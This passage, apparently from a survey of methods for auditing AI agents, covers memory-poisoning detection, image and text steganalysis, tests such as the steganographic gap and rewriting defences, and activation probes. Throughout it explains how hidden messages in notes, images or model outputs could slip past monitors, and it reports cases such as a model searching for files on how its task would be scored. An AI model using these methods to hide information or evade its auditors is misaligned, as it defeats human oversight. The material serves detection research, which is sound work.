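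A missing source is weak evidence of concealment. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that an agent may cite only some of the passages behind a memory, so an entry can look unsupported even though the full history supports it. Its audit method therefore checks each entry twice, once against the cited passages and once against a wider selection from the history.

Several recent systems protect provenance with digital signatures, which *MutMem* (2026) calls an active research area. Most of them are meant to stop outsiders from planting false memories. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each entry, stores its hash in an append-only log, and records which earlier entries influenced it. The paper explains that a signature isn't enough, because an agent that reads a malicious web page and writes a summary of it will put a genuine signature on the summary. In six tests on simulated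 banking tasks, checking signatures alone stopped none of the attacks, while tracing the influence of earlier entries stopped them all. The limitation is more serious for an auditor who suspects the agent itself, because anything the agent hides in its own memory will also carry a valid signature.

In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) altered stored conversation histories and checked them against hashes of the originals. For each of three model families, the check caught all 126 alterations and raised no false alarms. A hash comparison should achieve this, but a misleading entry that the agent saved in the normal way would still pass. Methods that looked for suspicious patterns in the text flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

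Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested whether a log of an agent's actions can reveal that a planted memory has influenced it. The detector looked for sessions in which an agent read from its memory and then sent a message. In one comparison, it flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent had used a logged tool to fetch the memory. It flagged none of the 57 in which the harness, the software surrounding the model, had inserted the memory into the prompt automatically, because the log of tool calls contained no read. Claude Code also loads its memory index automatically, so an auditor would need the harness to log what it loads as well as what the agent requests.

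Even with complete logs, the pattern was a poor sign of wrongdoing, because agents often look something up before writing to someone. Across tests with 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. Leong recommended the detector as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the recommendation.

None of these experiments tested whether an auditor could find information that an agent had concealed in its own versioned memory. The detection rates are for altered records and planted instructions, where the auditor has an original to compare against or a known attack to look for. If the invoicing agent hid account numbers in the wording of a delivery note it had been asked to update, the saved versions would show the agent making an expected edit at the expected time.

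## Finding hidden messages in images and other media

To find a message hidden in a photograph, an auditor has to test the numbers that make up the image, because a check of the file format would not find it. Small changes to many of these numbers are invisible. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) shows two copies of one photograph that look the same, though one contains a chapter of a Lewis Carroll poem, compressed to about 14,700 bits. One photograph would therefore have room for several notes as long as those in the hangman study.

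A classic test compares how often an image contains each of two values that differ only in their last binary digit, the lowest bit. Simple hiding programs replace the lowest bits with the bits of an encrypted message, about half of which are ones. Suppose an image has the value 2 in 600 places and the value 3 in 200. If a program overwrites the lowest bit in all 800 places, each value will end up in about 400. Clean images rarely have such even counts, so the auditor measures how far the counts are from each pair's average, using a chi-square score like the one for encrypted disk clusters. A low score is suspicious. JPEG files store 64 coefficients for each block of 8 by 8 pixels instead of the pixels themselves, and the same test works on the coefficients. But it fails against any program that keeps the counts as they were.

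### Clean and altered covers as two distributions

Let $P_c$ give the probability that a clean source produces each possible image $x$, and let $P_s$ give the same for a source that hides messages. The auditor sees an image and has to decide which source it came from. The more alike the two distributions are, the more mistakes the auditor will make. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

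$$D(P_c \,\|\, P_s) = \sum_x P_c(x) \ln \frac{P_c(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

The formula divides the probability that the clean source produces an image by the probability that the hiding source does, takes the logarithm, and averages it over the clean source's images. The average is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The elements of $x$ can be pixels, JPEG coefficients or the motion data in a video, so the theory covers other media too.

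The divergence limits every detector, including those nobody has invented yet. If $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate, then a bound that El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, use gives

$$\alpha + \beta \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P_c \,\|\, P_s)}$$

They write the two distributions in the opposite order, but the bound holds either way.

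Suppose the lowest bit is a one in 60% of places in clean images from a certain camera, and in 50% of places in images full of hidden data. For a single bit,

$$D = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020$$

and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.90. Guessing gives 1, so one bit tells the auditor very little. If the bits are independent, their divergences add up. With 25 bits the minimum falls to about 0.50, and with 100 it reaches zero, which means the bound no longer rules out an almost perfect detector.

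A hiding method has perfect security if $P_s = P_c$. The divergence is then zero, and no test can do better than guessing. To achieve this, the sender has to know the cover distribution exactly. They could then run an encrypted message through a decompression program built for that distribution to produce images with exactly the right frequencies, and the receiver would compress the images to recover the message. Nobody has an exact model of photographs, so Barni and colleagues conclude that every practical method for digital media is imperfect. A language model, however, computes the probability of every word it writes, so messages hidden in its text are harder for an auditor to detect.

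### The square root law

Since senders can't reach perfect security with photographs, they have to limit how much they hide. According to the square root law, the amount they can hide at a given risk of detection grows only with the square root of the amount of cover. In an example from El-Arsh and colleagues, a cover with four times as many elements can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk, so the number of hidden bits per element halves.

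The camera example shows why. If a sender overwrites 10% of the lowest bits, the share of ones falls from 60% to 59%, which is a drop of 25 ones in 2,500 bits. The number of ones in clean material varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 24.5, so a drop of 25 could easily be chance. The drop grows in proportion to the number of bits, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

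| Bits examined | Hidden bits at a fixed 10% | Drop, in standard deviations | Hidden bits that keep the drop at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | 1.0 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 500 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4.1 | 1,000 |

A sender who keeps hiding data at the same rate will therefore almost certainly be caught eventually. This is a reason to test all of an agent's images together. Cisco's *Steganographic Key Leakage Through Payload Metadata* points out that steganalysis has traditionally examined one object at a time. A rate too low to detect in a single image may be detectable across a thousand.

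Pooling makes a message of fixed size harder to detect. The 250 hidden bits shift the count by one standard deviation among 2,500 bits, but by only a quarter of one among 40,000. If an agent hid a single short note and then produced ordinary images for a year, the note would be harder to find in the whole collection than in a small batch from the day it was hidden. The auditor should test both the whole collection and small batches, and the agent's transcripts may help choose the batches.

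The law gives only a proportion, so an auditor can't use it alone to calculate how many bits a particular image could hold safely. That number also depends on the image's content. Barni and colleagues explain that changes to blue sky or blurred areas are easier to detect than changes to sand or grass.

The law also depends on assumptions about the hiding method. El-Arsh and colleagues call it valid for any method of hiding or detection, but Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, recommend taking such results "with a pinch of salt". They cite models in which the hidden amount can grow in direct proportion to the size of the cover, and attribute the disagreement to different views of which hiding methods are realistic. The law applies only if hiding leaves some statistical trace, which a perfectly secure method does not.

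The auditor must also know what clean material looks like. Che and colleagues proved this for a noisy communication line on which a sender may or may not be transmitting. If the eavesdropper knows the line's noise level exactly, the number of bits the sender can hide grows with the square root of the number of times the line is used, but it can grow in direct proportion to use if the eavesdropper knows only that the noise lies within a range. The same can happen with images. If anywhere from 58% to 61% of the bits from clean cameras are ones, an auditor who finds 59% can't tell from that figure whether a message is hidden, however many bits they count.

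The usual form of the law also describes very large covers and makes assumptions about how their elements depend on each other. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) tested the law with neural networks in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*. They hid 0.4 bits per pixel in images of 256 by 256 pixels. For images with four times as many pixels, a version of the law with a small logarithmic correction predicted equal risk at 0.225 bits per pixel. But a network trained on each size was right 69% of the time on the small images and 62% on the large ones, so the risk was not equal. The researchers then adjusted the hidden amounts until a second network was about equally accurate on both sizes, at 76% to 77%. The large images then held about 3.2 times as many hidden bits as the small ones, well above the factor of two that the law gives without the correction.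 Neither network is an ideal detector, so this doesn't refute the law, but an auditor who relies on real detectors may face more hidden data than the law suggests.

### BOSS and ALASKA

Public competitions have tested how close real detectors come to these limits. In the first large one, the BOSS challenge of 2010, competitors had to identify which images in a test set contained hidden messages. The challenge encouraged detectors that combine many statistical measurements. ALASKA (2020), the website of a later competition, criticises the BOSS images for being too alike. They came from eight cameras, and all were uncompressed, greyscale, the same size and processed identically. Researchers had begun to design methods tailored to this dataset.

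*The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* (Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, 2019) describes a contest, held from September 2018 to March 2019, that was meant to reflect the constraints on a forensic examiner. *Modern Steganalysis*, a set of slides from a member of the winning team, lists what made it harder. The 5,000 test images were colour JPEGs of many sizes and quality settings. The organisers had randomly resized, sharpened or denoised them, and had used four methods to hide the messages. Competitors ranked the images from most to least suspicious instead of giving yes-or-no answers, so the organisers could measure error rates at any threshold. The main score was the share of images with hidden messages that a team missed when it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones.

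Four competitors missed fewer than 55%, according to the final results from ALASKA (2019).

| Competitor | Altered images missed at 5% false positives | Lowest average of the two error rates | False positive rate when finding half the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binghamton University | 25.2% | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Shenzhen University | 51.6% | 25.2% | 5.9% |
| Third place | 53.8% | 26.3% | 7.7% |
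| Fourth place | 54.2% | 25.8% | 7.7% |

Binghamton's lead shows the risk of relying on a single detector. Until its first entry in November, the best entry missed 55%, and an auditor using that system could not have known that another team could find far more. The detectors also disagreed about individual images. The organisers compared the 500 images that each leading entry ranked most suspicious and the 500 it ranked least suspicious, and found that Binghamton's choices overlapped with those of its three closest rivals by only about 35%. Running two good detectors may therefore find images that either one alone would miss.

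All four teams used deep learning. Barni and colleagues credit neural networks with large gains in accuracy against nearly every hiding method, although researchers have also used them to improve the hiding. Networks designed to recognise objects need some changes before they work well here, because they average neighbouring pixels early on to bring out the content of the picture. Averaging weakens the faint noise that a steganalyst uses as evidence, and the content makes that noise harder to detect.

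The second ALASKA contest, in 2020, used 80,000 images from more than 40 cameras, including phones and tablets. Competitors had 75,000 images for training, in clean and altered versions, and 5,000 for the test. The organisers used three hiding methods and three JPEG quality settings, and hid longer messages in more complex images. They also changed the scoring to emphasise accuracy at low false positive rates. This suits an examiner with many clean files, but the scores can't be compared directly with those from 2019.

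Even these contests gave competitors help that an auditor would not have. In the first, the organisers supplied 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered training images, so teams could learn what the hiding methods did before they saw the test. An auditor may have no examples of an agent's hidden messages and may not know whether any exist.

### When the training images come from a different source

A detector learns what clean images look like from its training set. If the auditor's images come from another source, ordinary differences between the sources can look like hidden data or mask it. Planolles and colleagues measured a mild case of this mismatch, using images from the same collection that differed only in size. They trained one type of network separately on each of three sizes and tested each trained network on all three.

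| Trained on images of | Accuracy at 256 × 256 | Accuracy at 512 × 512 | Accuracy at 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 72.8% |
| 512 × 512 | 73.5% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| 1024 × 1024 | 71.8% | 75.0% | 76.8% |

In each column, the network trained on that image size scored highest. Another type of network lost more when the training and test sizes differed. On the smallest images, it scored 69.5% when trained on that size and 60.9% when trained on the largest. Training on a mixture of sizes reduced the losses but did not remove them.

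A detector's overall accuracy can also stay the same while the mix of errors changes. One network trained on medium-sized images was right about 76% of the time on both smaller and larger ones. On the smaller images, it wrongly flagged 29% of clean images and missed 19% of altered ones. On the larger images, it wrongly flagged 16% and missed 31%. An auditor who measured the false positive rate on large images and then searched small ones would get nearly twice as many false positives as expected.

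Ker and colleagues (2013) argued in *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World* that most published results, including their own, applied only "in laboratory conditions", and that the problems researchers studied had arguably become disconnected from real use. Planolles and colleagues describe the usual laboratory test as one in which the analyst knows the size of the message and how the image was processed, down to the compression settings. Assuming such an unusually well-informed analyst is a sensible way to judge whether a hiding method is safe, but it makes the results too optimistic as a forecast of what an auditor will find. ALASKA was partly a response to this problem, and after the first contest its organisers still thought that much of the work on robust detection remained to be done.

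### A search of two million online images

Provos and Honeyman had already searched for hidden messages in two million JPEG images downloaded from eBay auctions. Newspapers had reported, without giving any technical evidence, that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on sites such as eBay. They ran a program called Stegdetect on the images to look for statistical traces of three publicly available hiding tools. Since a trace was only grounds for suspicion, they then used a second program to try to extract a message from each suspicious image with a long list of likely passwords. They found no hidden messages.

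Hardly anyone may have been hiding messages on eBay, or the search may have missed the messages that were there. Tests on about 1,500 photographs from one camera partly support both explanations. Stegdetect missed only about 2% of messages hidden with the simplest tool, JSteg, so the scan is good evidence that eBay sellers were not using JSteg in large numbers. It missed between 15% and 60% of those hidden with JPHide and around 60% of those hidden with an older version of OutGuess. The newest version of OutGuess preserved the statistics that Stegdetect measured, so Stegdetect could not detect its messages at all. A 2001 press report quoted on Slashdot similarly said that the researchers had aimed their methods at tools already released on the internet.

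If the collection had contained ten messages hidden with JPHide, Stegdetect would probably have flagged between four and nine of them. Of those, the researchers could have confirmed only the ones whose owners had chosen a password on the list.

The scan therefore provides little evidence about careful senders with a private tool and a strong password, the kind the newspapers were worried about. An agent that can write its own software most resembles this kind of sender.

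The researchers later extended the search to a million images from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* reports that Stegdetect marked about 20,000 of them (2%) as suspicious and that the password list had 1.8 million words and phrases. Stegdetect had raised no false alarms in the tests on one camera, so if most of the flagged Usenet images were clean, as seems likely, this is the loss of accuracy that Ker and colleagues later warned about. The number of images to check has grown since then. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* (Steinebach, Liu and Ester, 2019) puts the number of new images on social networks at up to 100 million a day, enough for even a low false positive rate to produce more alarms than anyone could check.

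Criminals' software provides more evidence from the field. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, need to receive orders without attracting attention. Cisco describes their designers as starting to use steganography, "fortunately in a very naive way". The agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident also made little use of disguise. Both observations have the same weakness as the eBay scan, because investigators are most likely to find and describe the storage that is easiest to notice.

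### Images in an agent's files

As with downloaded software, a company can often avoid the statistical problem by comparing an image with its original. The auditor can download a photograph again, or redraw a chart from the same data, and look for differences.

Some images, such as those the agent made with an image generator, have no original to compare against. A detector trained on photographs may also be unreliable on these images, because a generator is a new source with its own patterns. ANR's *CE39*, a project record from France's national research agency, lists a 2024 paper by Méreur, Mallet and Cogranne on whether deepfakes could help people hide messages by exploiting the mismatch between sources.

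An operator can also destroy hidden messages without looking for them. Provos and Honeyman describe steganographic information as fragile, because changes to the cover medium may destroy it. The harness could resize and recompress every image before the agent can open it again. This would reduce image quality somewhat, and it would have to be done to every copy the agent could reach, including copies held by outside services. It would also be less effective against methods borrowed from digital watermarking. Barni and colleagues explain that watermarks usually have to survive such changes and carry relatively little data as a result. That makes it hard to hide a long document, but a ten-digit account number needs only about 33 bits.

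## Finding hidden messages in text written by agents

Agents write far more text than images, and any of that text could hold a message that a plain reading would miss. Auditors need to search a model's ordinary outputs as well as its saved notes, because Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi show in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (2026) that those outputs can also carry state when someone feeds them back to the model.

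Text differs from photographs in that anyone with the language model, the prompt and the sampling settings can compute the exact probability of every candidate token. An auditor can use these probabilities to learn what text without a hidden message looks like, but someone hiding a message can use them to avoid the small statistical errors that most steganalysis relies on. Some published schemes leave the distribution of the text unchanged, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Against these schemes, a detector that examines only the text can do no better than chance.

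### Classifiers trained on examples

Many detectors are neural networks that learn from texts with and without hidden messages. Yan and colleagues review 60 detection methods and 148 hiding methods, and find that detection has been slower to adapt to large language models. Researchers mostly test detectors on film reviews, tweets and news articles. To check whether a new hiding method can be caught, they most often use detectors from 2019 and 2020. A claim that a method escapes detection may therefore mean only that it escapes fairly old detectors.

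A classifier trained on film reviews will also suffer from source mismatch when it reads an agent's project notes. Retraining it on the agent's own text could reduce the mismatch. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because the auditor would need to know which examples were clean, meaning free of hidden messages, before training the classifier to detect them. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so clean examples from one may not suit another.

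Some researchers skip the training and ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious. This takes few resources, but Anwar and colleagues point out that hidden messages can look entirely normal and that strange text can be a harmless by-product of training.

### Scoring text under the model that wrote it

An auditor who has the model can check whether its words are about as surprising as they should be. The surprise of a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The model's probabilities also predict the average surprise at each position, which is the entropy $H_t$. For a text of $n$ tokens, the auditor can compute

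$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[-\ln p_t(s_t) - H_t\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the token that actually appears at position $t$. If software drew the tokens in the normal way, $D$ should be close to zero.

Suppose the model always has three candidates, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected surprise is 0.80. A crude hiding method that picks the first two candidates equally often and never picks the third would raise the average surprise to 0.98. In 25 tokens, that excess is 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. It grows to 2.6 standard deviations in 100 tokens and 5.2 in 400. As with images, testing many notes together helps if the hiding continues from note to note.

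The calculation also needs the exact prompt, which some harnesses don't save, and the full probabilities, which a company using a closed model may have to request from the provider. A high score can also have an innocent explanation, such as a person editing the note after the agent wrote it.

### Comparing what two readers can do with a text

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that looks at what a text lets its readers do. One reader, the receiver, may know the code. If the auditor suspects that an agent is writing to itself, the receiver is the same model. The other reader, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. If $U$ is the best score a reader can achieve, the steganographic gap is

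$$\Delta = \left(U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{without}}\right) - \left(U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{with}} - U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{without}}\right)$$

If a note raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The receiver extracted useful information from the note that the sentinel could not. The test doesn't depend on statistical traces, so it could in principle expose even a message that leaves the text's distribution unchanged.

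To test this, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications using a code that revealed the applicant's nationality, and to decide each loan from the summary. In this artificial dataset, nationality fully determined the correct decision. Income and expenses predicted it only about 70% of the time, so a reader who missed the code could not do much better than that. The researchers trained a comparison decoder, the sentinel, on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It predicted the correct decision for 68.2% of other ordinary summaries, close to the 70% limit. They then gave it summaries that used each of six codes.

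| What carried the nationality | Receiver's accuracy | Comparison decoder's accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| Style of lists | 100% | 66% | 34 |
| Choice between two words | 100% | 73% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 74% | 27 |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 52% | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 72% | 28 |

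The test detected all six codes, with the largest gaps for coded headings and invented risk categories. Summaries with coded headings were longer and more tentative than those the decoder was trained on, which led it to approve nearly everyone. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, so about a third of the measured gap came from unfamiliar style rather than hidden information. Rewriting did not help with the invented risk categories, which the receiver ignored but which misled the decoder.

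A gap can also reflect a difference in ability. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three models to hide short messages in ordinary answers, then gave all three the same 158 coded texts and the same decoding rule. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. If an auditor had used Gemini as the receiver and Claude as the sentinel, the gap would have been large even though neither model had secret knowledge. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels of different strengths. If the gap persists with the strongest one, hidden information becomes a more likely explanation, but the gap can't show that anyone meant to hide it.

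The auditor also has to choose the right task. In one experiment, researchers scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning about mathematics problems but left the numerals unchanged. The gap was near zero for finding the answer, because the numerals were enough, but large for telling whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. An auditor of the invoicing agent could give a delivery note to a fresh copy of the agent and to another model, and ask both for the customer's account number. This would find nothing if the note concealed a reminder about a failing test instead. It would also fail if the agent deliberately did badly, or if the information became useful only later.

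In the loan experiment, the researchers planted the codes themselves and knew which question to ask. The high scores show that the gap responds to hidden information, but they don't measure recall on unknown codes or the false positive rate on an agent's everyday notes.

### The STEGOGUARD-LM evaluation

In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) followed hidden messages from a sender, through a detector and a rewriting step, to a receiver who tried to read them. Two open-weight models wrote 160 clean answers on conversational and technical topics, and the researchers tried to make three altered versions of each. The first hid about one bit per token in the choice of tokens, which required access to the model's probabilities. The second swapped synonyms and held one to four bits. The third added invisible characters, which a simple scanner can handle. All three methods worked for 104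 of the answers, giving 416 texts including the clean versions.

The detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on how probable two small language models found the text. Neither model had written the text, which is realistic for an outside auditor but means the detector could not use the exact distribution the text came from. The researchers always tested the detector on a topic it had not seen in training. They used a strict threshold, intended to flag 1% of clean answers, and a more sensitive one. A language model rewrote the flagged answers, and software removed invisible characters from any text that contained them. For comparison, the researchers also rewrote every text, flagged or not.

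| Result (out of 104) | Strict threshold | Sensitive threshold | Rewriting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 51 | 104 | 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 1 | 72 | 103 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers rewritten | 1 | 35 | 104 |

With the strict threshold, the detector flagged one synonym message in 104, the same rate as for clean answers. The rewriter could have stopped nearly all of these messages, but it never received them. With the sensitive threshold, the system stopped many more messages but also rewrote a third of the clean answers.

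This weakness does not show in the overall scores. At the sensitive threshold, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.893. But three-quarters of the test texts contained hidden messages, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 0.857. An auditor should ask for separate results for each hiding method and for clean text of the kind the agent writes.

The synonym method carried only four bits per answer, so a sender would need at least nine answers to pass on a ten-digit account number, and an auditor could examine them together. In a further test with 48 answers and the sensitive threshold, the researchers let the sender switch methods after each failure. By the final round, 19 bits got through, compared with 10 for a sender who never changed anything. The gain came from only six answers and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple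 comparisons.

### Rewriting everything as a precaution

A company that rewrites every text doesn't need a detector. The harness could rewrite each of the agent's notes before the agent rereads it, and keep the original for the auditor. In the STEGOGUARD-LM test, rewriting everything stopped 207 of the 208 messages hidden in word or token choices. This result covers only whether the intended decoder could recover the complete message, so some information may have survived.

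Rewriting is weaker against messages carried by the meaning of a text, because a rewriter that keeps the meaning will keep the message too. Anwar and colleagues tried two sets of rewriting instructions on their coded loan summaries. After the milder rewriting, the receiver was right at least 84% of the time for five of the six codes. The more aggressive rewriting reduced its accuracy to between 38% and 74% for the four codes that used formatting or wording, but the receiver was still right 95% and 100% of the time for the two that used meaning.

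The aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. A language model that compared originals with rewrites judged that 16% of the rewrites had lost or changed relevant content. For example, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and one applicant's annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. On ordinary summaries, the comparison decoder's overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but the share of applications it correctly rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because the rewriting had removed details that counted against the applicant, such as high expenses.

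Dimgba and Williams report less visible harm. In their follow-up test, rewritten clean answers averaged about 0.96 in similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. However, the same model rewrote the answers and scored their similarity, and no person checked the results. An answer could also score high even if an amount, name or instruction had been changed or lost.

Rewriting therefore suits loose prose, such as a progress summary, much better than program code or an invoice. A harness could require every number in the original to reappear in the rewrite. This would prevent some errors but also preserve any message hidden in the numbers. Each rewrite also needs another model call.

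### Shorthand mistaken for code

Agents often write text that is hard for people to follow but hides nothing. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI lab Emergence saw agents develop shared slang and obscure phrases without being told to. The headline overstates this finding. Slang, like the abbreviated English that agents used for folder names on OpenAI's package server, is efficient for those who share the context. An outsider may need an explanation, but the writer has not tried to disguise the text as something else.

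Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish three behaviors in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. In steganographic reasoning, a model works through one topic in text that appears to be about another. In encoded reasoning, the text is illegible and isn't disguised as something innocent. In steganographic messaging, the model hides information it already has but does no reasoning in the hidden text. Other researchers use the terms differently. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, treat "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as synonyms, so an auditor who reads that a model can do one of these things should check what the researchers measured.

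Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of strange wording from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and say they can't tell whether it was harmless or an attempt at encoding. One useful check is to alter the odd text, as Schulz and colleagues did when they changed one value in a suspected code and looked at whether the error carried through to the model's answer. If the error carries through, the model is using the text, but it may not have meant to conceal anything.

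Auditors can also find codes that aren't there. If they try enough decoding rules, some will produce a short word by chance. For example, if each rule gives eight random bits, an auditor who tries 256 rules should expect one to produce any particular letter. But searching for only the expected pattern can miss real messages. Tailor and colleagues checked 7,200 answers that models had written under instructions to hide a message, and their software reconstructed 706 of the messages from patterns that the instructions had not specified. As a control, they looked for unrelated messages in 1,500 texts and found none. However, their software searched for a known message, and an auditor usually doesn't know the message. Tailor and colleagues also caution that a match shows a message can be reconstructed, but doesn't necessarily prove that the model encoded it on purpose.

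Asking a model to decode the text isn't a safe alternative. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini-3.5-Flash returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the changed one in four. It was probably guessing a likely word instead of reading each letter.

### Whether current models hide messages unprompted

Most of the latest evidence comes from searches that found no hidden messages. Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. In February, *NEST* (2026) concluded that agents did not yet require monitoring for steganography but recommended continued testing, and Salem and colleagues did not claim that current models spontaneously carry state through their outputs. METR also found no manipulated reasoning when it searched the July transcripts. These findings do not establish how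 often ordinary agent text contains hidden messages.

Researchers have tested what models could hide in text by asking them to do it. Schulz and colleagues gave eight leading models a hiding scheme and two worked examples. Several models could accurately pass on values they were given without raising a monitoring model's suspicion. Almost none could do hidden step-by-step reasoning accurately and without raising suspicion. GPT-5.5 managed it when the visible task was changed to listing many possible ways to pack a set of items, which left plenty of arbitrary choices. It got the hidden problem right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any intermediate steps.

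Training produced a similar pattern. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned to hide given values in about a hundred training steps but had not reliably learned hidden reasoning after 760, though on the packing task it learned hidden reasoning in about twenty. When researchers described a scheme to a much larger model and rewarded only the correct final answer, that model also began using the scheme. These results are reassuring about a scratchpad that must hide a long calculation but less so about stored notes, because an agent saving an account number needs only the easier skill of hiding a value it already has. Dimgba and Williams also cite research in which agents with tools built sophisticated hiding systems.

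Developers have begun to test their own models for hidden messages. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi notes that Anthropic used one such test to rule out steganographic communication by that model. Anwar and colleagues describe how the test works. The developer takes reasoning that the finished model wrote for problems it solved correctly and has another model rewrite it. The developer then trains one copy of the original base model on the rewritten reasoning and another on the unaltered text. If both copies perform equally well, the finished model probably didn't rely on anything that the rewriting removed. Anwar and colleagues object that the result would be the same if the rewriting had left a hidden code in place, as it often did in their loan experiment. If the copy trained on rewritten text does worse, the rewriting may simply have damaged the reasoning. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning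 Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, a post from December 2026, Shiromani and three co-authors address the narrower question of whether a given model is capable of steganographic reasoning at all.

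## Looking for concealed knowledge inside the model

An agent normally has to store what it learns outside the model, but training can also put information into the model's weights, where a search of the agent's files won't find it. A model might have learned a password this way, or a habit of adding bugs to code under certain conditions. It can also leave something out of its report on a task, such as having come across the answer by accident. An auditor can look for such knowledge by questioning the model or by examining the numbers it computes. Questioning is a black-box method, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Examining the numbers is a white-box method, available to the developer and to anyone who runs an open-weight model, but not normally to a company that rents a model over the internet.

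### Questioning by an investigator agent

An investigator agent is a language model that questions another model, the target, and uses the replies to decide what to ask next. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built one to compare auditing tools in *AuditBench* (2026). It can write the target's standing instructions and hold long conversations with it. After generating 25,000 tokens, the investigator must list ten guesses about what the target is hiding, and another model checks whether any is right.

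Direct questions often fail if the target has been trained to deny its secret. The investigator can instead try prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the target's answer and letting the target continue. The investigator can also ask the target to write the user's next message instead of a reply, or remove the chat format and have the target continue plain text. These methods may work because training against disclosure mostly covers what a model says as an assistant, so the secret can still appear in other kinds of text.

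In a test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, no model was particularly good at keeping a secret over long conversations. Each model received a password and an instruction never to reveal it, even in its reasoning. An investigator then tried to extract the password in 50 separate conversations with each model. The result is encouraging for auditors, but Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) cautions that a secret may be harder to keep when it is in the prompt. An investigator might have less success with a secret that the model learned in training, or one in a memory file that nobody loaded for the interview.

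### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of one concept in these numbers. To build one for concealment, an auditor could write pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether an agent hides an action or reports it. The auditor runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

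$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{hides}} - \bar{h}_{\text{reports}}$$

The score for a new activation $h$ is $w \cdot h$, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for hiding and (1, 2) for reporting. Then $w$ is (3, −1), and the two averages score 11 and 1. With a threshold of 6, halfway between them, the probe would flag an activation of (3, 2), which scores 7, but not one of (2, 1), which scores 5.

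Probes have been in use for some years. In 2024, for example, researchers used them to detect misbehaviour in "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared.

A sparse autoencoder covers many concepts at once, while a probe finds only the one its builder chose. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of components, called features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic experimented with these features when assessing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, then used them on a larger scale to screen samples of Mythos Preview's training transcripts.

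In that screening, software flagged a transcript if a chosen feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. This rule will wrongly flag roughly one ordinary transcript in a hundred for each feature. A Claude model therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the target was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the target searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored.

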